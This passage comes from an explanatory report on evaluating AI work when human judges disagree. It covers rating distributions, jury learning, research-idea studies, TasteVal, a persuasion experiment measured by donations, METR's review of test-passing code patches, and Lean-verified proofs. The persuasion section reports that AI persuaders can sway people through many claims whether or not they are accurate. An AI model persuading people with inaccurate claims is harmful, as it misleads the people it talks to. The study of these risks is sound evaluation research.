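| Half give 2 and half give 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Half give 1 and half give 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone gives 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The average can't distinguish between the first three predictions. Manhattan distance identifies the correct one, but gives no credit for predicting a split between 2 and 4. Wasserstein distance does, so the competition uses it for rating scales and keeps Manhattan distance for unordered categories.

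The competition also asked systems to predict each rater's ratings. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave language models examples of a person's earlier ratings and found that the models could predict that person's new ratings well. Combining these individual predictions also produced competitive predictions of the overall distribution of ratings.

Another option is to report results by group, as in the creative writing study where trained writers and general readers preferred different passages. This works well when the groups are relevant to how people will use the AI. For example, the law firm could report scores from lawyers and clients separately. But a group's average can still hide disagreement between its members.

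### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the evaluator choose whose opinions count. The system learns from a large set of online comments that people rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. It then predicts the score each of those people would give a new comment, using the text, the person's past ratings and the groups they belong to.

The evaluator then chooses the makeup of a jury of 12, for example how many members should be women or conservatives. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted scores within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

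A standard classifier, which predicts one score for everyone, had an average error of 0.90 points in predicting individual ratings. Adding information about raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement, so a report that divided the results only by demographic group would miss much of the difference between raters. The error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65, close to the error for other groups.

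Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 online moderators to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data. On average, they reversed the standard classifier's verdict of "toxic" or "not toxic" on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of human raters disagreed about the reversed comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. Some reversals may have come from using a different model rather than from the choice of jurors. The reversals also don't show that the new verdicts were better, because the method is meant to let people choose different standards.

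Later methods have improved some of the predictions. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tested a model with separate components that can specialize in different groups' judgements. Jury learning was often among the next-best methods across their five datasets. However, it did much worse on a large set of toxicity ratings, where the new model was best for every demographic group. A fine-tuned language model did best on a safety dataset where demographics predicted little. Evaluators would therefore need to check which method works on their own data before trusting its predictions about any group.

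*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses "jury" in a different sense, to mean a group of AI judges that a program selects for each text according to their predicted reliability. More reliable judges also get more weight. This may produce more accurate scores when there is a good human reference, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide which humans should provide that reference.

### Small panels and careless raters

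Measuring the spread of opinion takes many raters per item, as the earlier comparison of rater budgets found. If the public is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, a panel of four will be unanimous one time in eight. If 90% of people would say yes, a panel of four will disagree about a third of the time. Many datasets have panels this small. The five that Xu and colleagues used range from about three ratings per item to 123.

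This is a strong objection to publishing a detailed distribution for each memo, but a weaker one to reporting disagreement across a whole test. Two lawyers per memo are too few to show how opinion divides on any one memo, but with 500 memos the firm can estimate the overall disagreement rate fairly precisely. It could then hire a larger panel for the kinds of memo that cause most disputes. Models such as jury learning can also predict missing opinions, though a prediction is weaker evidence than an actual answer.

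Careless raters are a harder problem, because their mistakes can look like minority opinions. Suppose everyone thinks a memo deserves a 3 out of 5, but a fifth of the raters click at random. About 8% of the ratings will be a 1 or 2, and another 8% will be a 4 or 5. A reader might conclude the memo has a few passionate critics and admirers.

One dataset in the LeWiDi competition comes from *VariErr NLI*, but the competition used only the labels raters gave before reviewing them for errors. Systems could therefore earn credit for predicting mistakes that the raters would have rejected.

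*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends pilot studies, practice rounds and short tasks to reduce such errors before anyone analyses the disagreement. Evaluators can also show raters some items twice, since people with a real opinion should usually give the same answer again. The success of jury learning is some evidence that carelessness doesn't explain all disagreement, because knowing who the rater was wouldn't help predict random clicks. But a lazy rater who always picks the middle score is also easy to predict, so consistency alone doesn't prove that someone read the work.

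### Someone still has to choose

Even if the law firm knows the exact distribution of ratings for each memo, its choice depends on its priorities. It should send the mediocre memo if it mainly wants to avoid advice that anyone considers useless, or the divisive one if it wants the best chance of delighting a client. Averaging hides this choice by applying a single rule for combining opinions, which treats a 1 and a 5 as equivalent to two 3s. Publishing the spread lets people with different priorities apply different rules.

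No rule will satisfy everyone. Liu and colleagues point to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet certain reasonable conditions at once. Jury learning doesn't avoid the problem, because the firm could get almost any score it wanted by choosing the jury. A jury with six members from each side of the divide would give the divisive memo an average of 3 again. If nine of the 12 jurors liked blunt advice, the average would be 4.

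Gordon and colleagues accept that someone could use jury learning to exclude a relevant group, and that a company might blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that the people affected can challenge it. This makes jury learning easier to challenge than an ordinary average, which also depends on who rated the work. The company should still choose its jury before seeing the scores.

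For some decisions, the firm doesn't have to combine the opinions. If half its clients like blunt memos and half like cautious ones, it can ask each client which they prefer. It needs a common rule only when everyone has to receive the same memo or it can afford only one AI system.

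## Can measured outcomes replace opinions of quality?

Every method so far relies on somebody's opinion of the memo. In outcome-based measurement, evaluators instead put the work to use and record the result. The law firm, for example, could wait to see what happens when its client follows the advice. If the client leaves the supply contract early and pays no damages, the advice worked, regardless of what the panel thought of the memo's style.

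When raters disagree, measured outcomes may show which of them was right. But bad advice can also turn out well, for example if it gives a supplier grounds to sue and the supplier decides not to.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Reviewers often have to judge research ideas before anyone knows whether they work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for new ways to prompt language models. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI's ideas from people's. Then 79 reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

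The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. But the reviewers agreed poorly about individual ideas. The researchers split the reviewers of each idea in half and used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half's scores put these ideas in the same groups 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Reviewers of finished papers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment agreed 66.0% of the time by the same measure.

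The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10). The human baseline was modest, since most of the writers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 19 written by people and 24 by the AI. Each researcher chose some topics, received a random idea on one of them, and had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method, and they spent 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing whether an idea came from a person or the AI.

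| | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four once researchers had carried them out. The AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on every measure. However, the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. Their lead after the projects were finished is significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but on none if each idea counts once. The second test is safer because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

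Some of the reversal may be luck. Among the ideas that researchers carried out, the AI's proposals led by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness, compared with about 0.4 in the full first study. If a few AI ideas had received generous reviews, a second set of reviews would have lowered their scores even without any experiments. This could explain up to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point reversal on effectiveness.

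A proposal's score also poorly predicted the finished project's score. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. Weak correlations aren't surprising with so few ideas and such noisy reviews, but they give no reason to trust reviewers' predictions.

Reviewers often assumed that a proposal's experiments would succeed. With a finished project, they could see the results and also noticed problems such as missing comparisons and high running costs. One AI proposal called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost their planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

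The second stage gave reviewers better evidence but still relied on their opinions. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a point although the core methods had not changed, so disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' scores for everything else. To do without reviewers, Si and colleagues would have needed to compare the experimental results directly. But the projects had different goals, so somebody would have had to decide how much improvement in mathematics equaled a given reduction in bias.

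### Scoring the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every participant the same eight AI research tasks, each with a numerical score. The test measures how well a person or an AI model chooses experiments. The participant describes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes the code and runs it, and the participant uses the results to plan the next one. The agent uses Claude Opus 4.8 for every participant, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Participants see their scores on one set of data, but their final score comes from another, which makes it harder to win by picking a submission that scored well by chance.

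The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the expert and the AI needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / AI's computing time

If the expert needed 20 hours and the AI needed 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline was demanding because it used the best of at least two experts on each task. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

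No reviewer had to decide whether an experiment was a good choice, so rater disagreement can't explain the wide confidence interval. The interval is wide mainly because a model's multiplier often differs enormously between tasks. Adding tasks would narrow it.

Evaluators also have to decide which part of the result to report. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead measured how good the final results were, regardless of computing time, scores doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both figures come from the same attempts, but they give very different impressions of how fast AI is improving.

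The tasks are deliberately quick and easy to score, unlike much real research. In an extra experiment on four tasks, the researchers didn't tell the models how they would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, so the lower figure understates how well the model compares with them. *TasteVal* also doesn't test whether AI can choose problems worth solving, because its designers chose them.

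### Measuring persuasion by donations

People's actions after a conversation may be better evidence of whether it changed their minds than their survey answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation. AI models changed these ratings more than any group of human persuaders did, including elite debaters. But earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, so the fourth experiment measured donations.

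Participants chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

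The difference of 14.7p has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p, so the AI was clearly better at this task. The ratio of about three to one is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The researchers assigned participants at random and recorded how much each gave, so no panel had to agree on which conversations were persuasive.

The AI's lead depended heavily on when it was measured. When participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the lead was only 1.4p, and its confidence interval included zero. This later result would matter more than the first to a charity that wants regular donors, though not to one that wants a single gift.

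People can also be persuaded without being accurately informed. In the policy experiments, the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to whether the persuader's claims were inaccurate. An evaluator who selected AI systems only for persuasiveness might therefore favour one that made more false claims.

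### Code that passes its tests

Many software evaluations already measure an outcome, namely whether code passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark OpenAI had criticized, gives AI systems real problems from public software projects and tests their changes to the code, called patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study of whether maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, would accept these patches. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Nearly 90% of the patches had passed the tests.

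Because strict maintainers might reject good work from anyone, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches as a control. The projects had previously accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers may have applied stricter standards than the people who originally accepted the patches, and they lacked some of their usual checking tools. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would be adjusted to 50%.

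The models' acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points lower than their automated test scores before the adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. Without the human patches, METR would have attributed the difference of about 11 points to the AI, though the maintainers' strictness can explain it.

The adjustment is approximate because it assumes that every original patch deserved to be accepted and that maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, the earlier formula for graders with two error rates turns an observed 34% into a true rate of 41%, not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even if maintainers accept only 55% of good patches, a gap of about 16 points would remain.

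Some of the rejected patches had serious faults that the tests missed, such as not solving the problem or breaking other code. Others were badly written or didn't follow the project's standards. Whether this second group counts as failures depends on whether the evaluator wants code that works today or code that other people can maintain.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

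Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in public software projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well might fail. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found valid ones for only one problem.

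### Correct proofs and important ones

In mathematics, a computer can determine whether a proof is correct if its author writes it in a language such as Lean. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It contained 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a human referee could read.

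The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was correct, that the code compiled and proved exactly this statement, and that several proof-checking programs accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof on the day of its release. If two such programs disagreed, at least one would contain a mistake, whereas two lawyers may disagree about a memo without either being mistaken.

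Computers did most of this work, but experts had to check that the formal statement meant the same thing as the Riemann hypothesis. They had already done so because the statement was in Lean's standard mathematical library. This check is harder when a model produces hundreds of results on less familiar problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes such a case, in which OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and released the resulting papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. But a few days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

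A checker can't determine whether a result is important, even when the statement is right. Leech and colleagues note that the release included apparent solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models had compiled that list. They also link to differing opinions on whether this was the biggest day in the history of mathematics. Two mathematicians can accept the same proof and still disagree about whether the theorem matters, so a count of important proofs, unlike a count of correct ones, depends on opinion.

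Some researchers also accept delays to gain certainty. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster published three results related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

### What does it cost to wait for an outcome?

In the first study of research ideas, a review cost $25. In the second, each researcher earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an average project, before computing costs. Carrying out one idea therefore cost more than 100 times as much as a review. This expense is why outcome studies are often small. The second study's 43 projects were enough to show that scores for the AI's ideas fell further, but not whose ideas were better.

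The delay could be a bigger problem for the law firm than the money. A contract dispute may take years to resolve, and by then the firm will probably have replaced the AI system it was testing. *TasteVal* gets results within days because its tasks are small enough to run on one chip.

Chance also matters more when each item produces a single result. Suppose clients who follow the AI's memos get a good outcome 70% of the time, and clients who follow a colleague's get one 60% of the time. The firm would need about 180 clients in each group for this difference to be twice its standard error. It would also have to assign clients to the groups at random, because the AI would look better if it got the easier cases. And if partners stopped every memo they disliked, the firm would never learn what outcomes clients would have had by following those memos.

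The firm's lawyers may also disagree about which outcome to measure. A client might leave the contract without paying damages but lose a reliable supplier. One lawyer would call this a success, while another would say the memo should have recommended renegotiating. Measuring the outcome doesn't settle this disagreement, but the lawyers can discuss it before they know which system would benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly registered donations publicly as their main measure before collecting the data.

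Some work has no outcome separate from people's opinions. A short story is mainly meant to affect its readers, so an evaluator has to ask them whether it did. Sales can be measured, but they also depend on advertising and the author's fame.

Where outcomes exist, the firm doesn't have to wait for all of them. It could have its lawyers score every memo now, follow a random sample of the advice clients use, and check whose scores best predicted the results. If the lawyers who marked down blunt memos predicted disputes better, the firm would have a reason to give their scores more weight.
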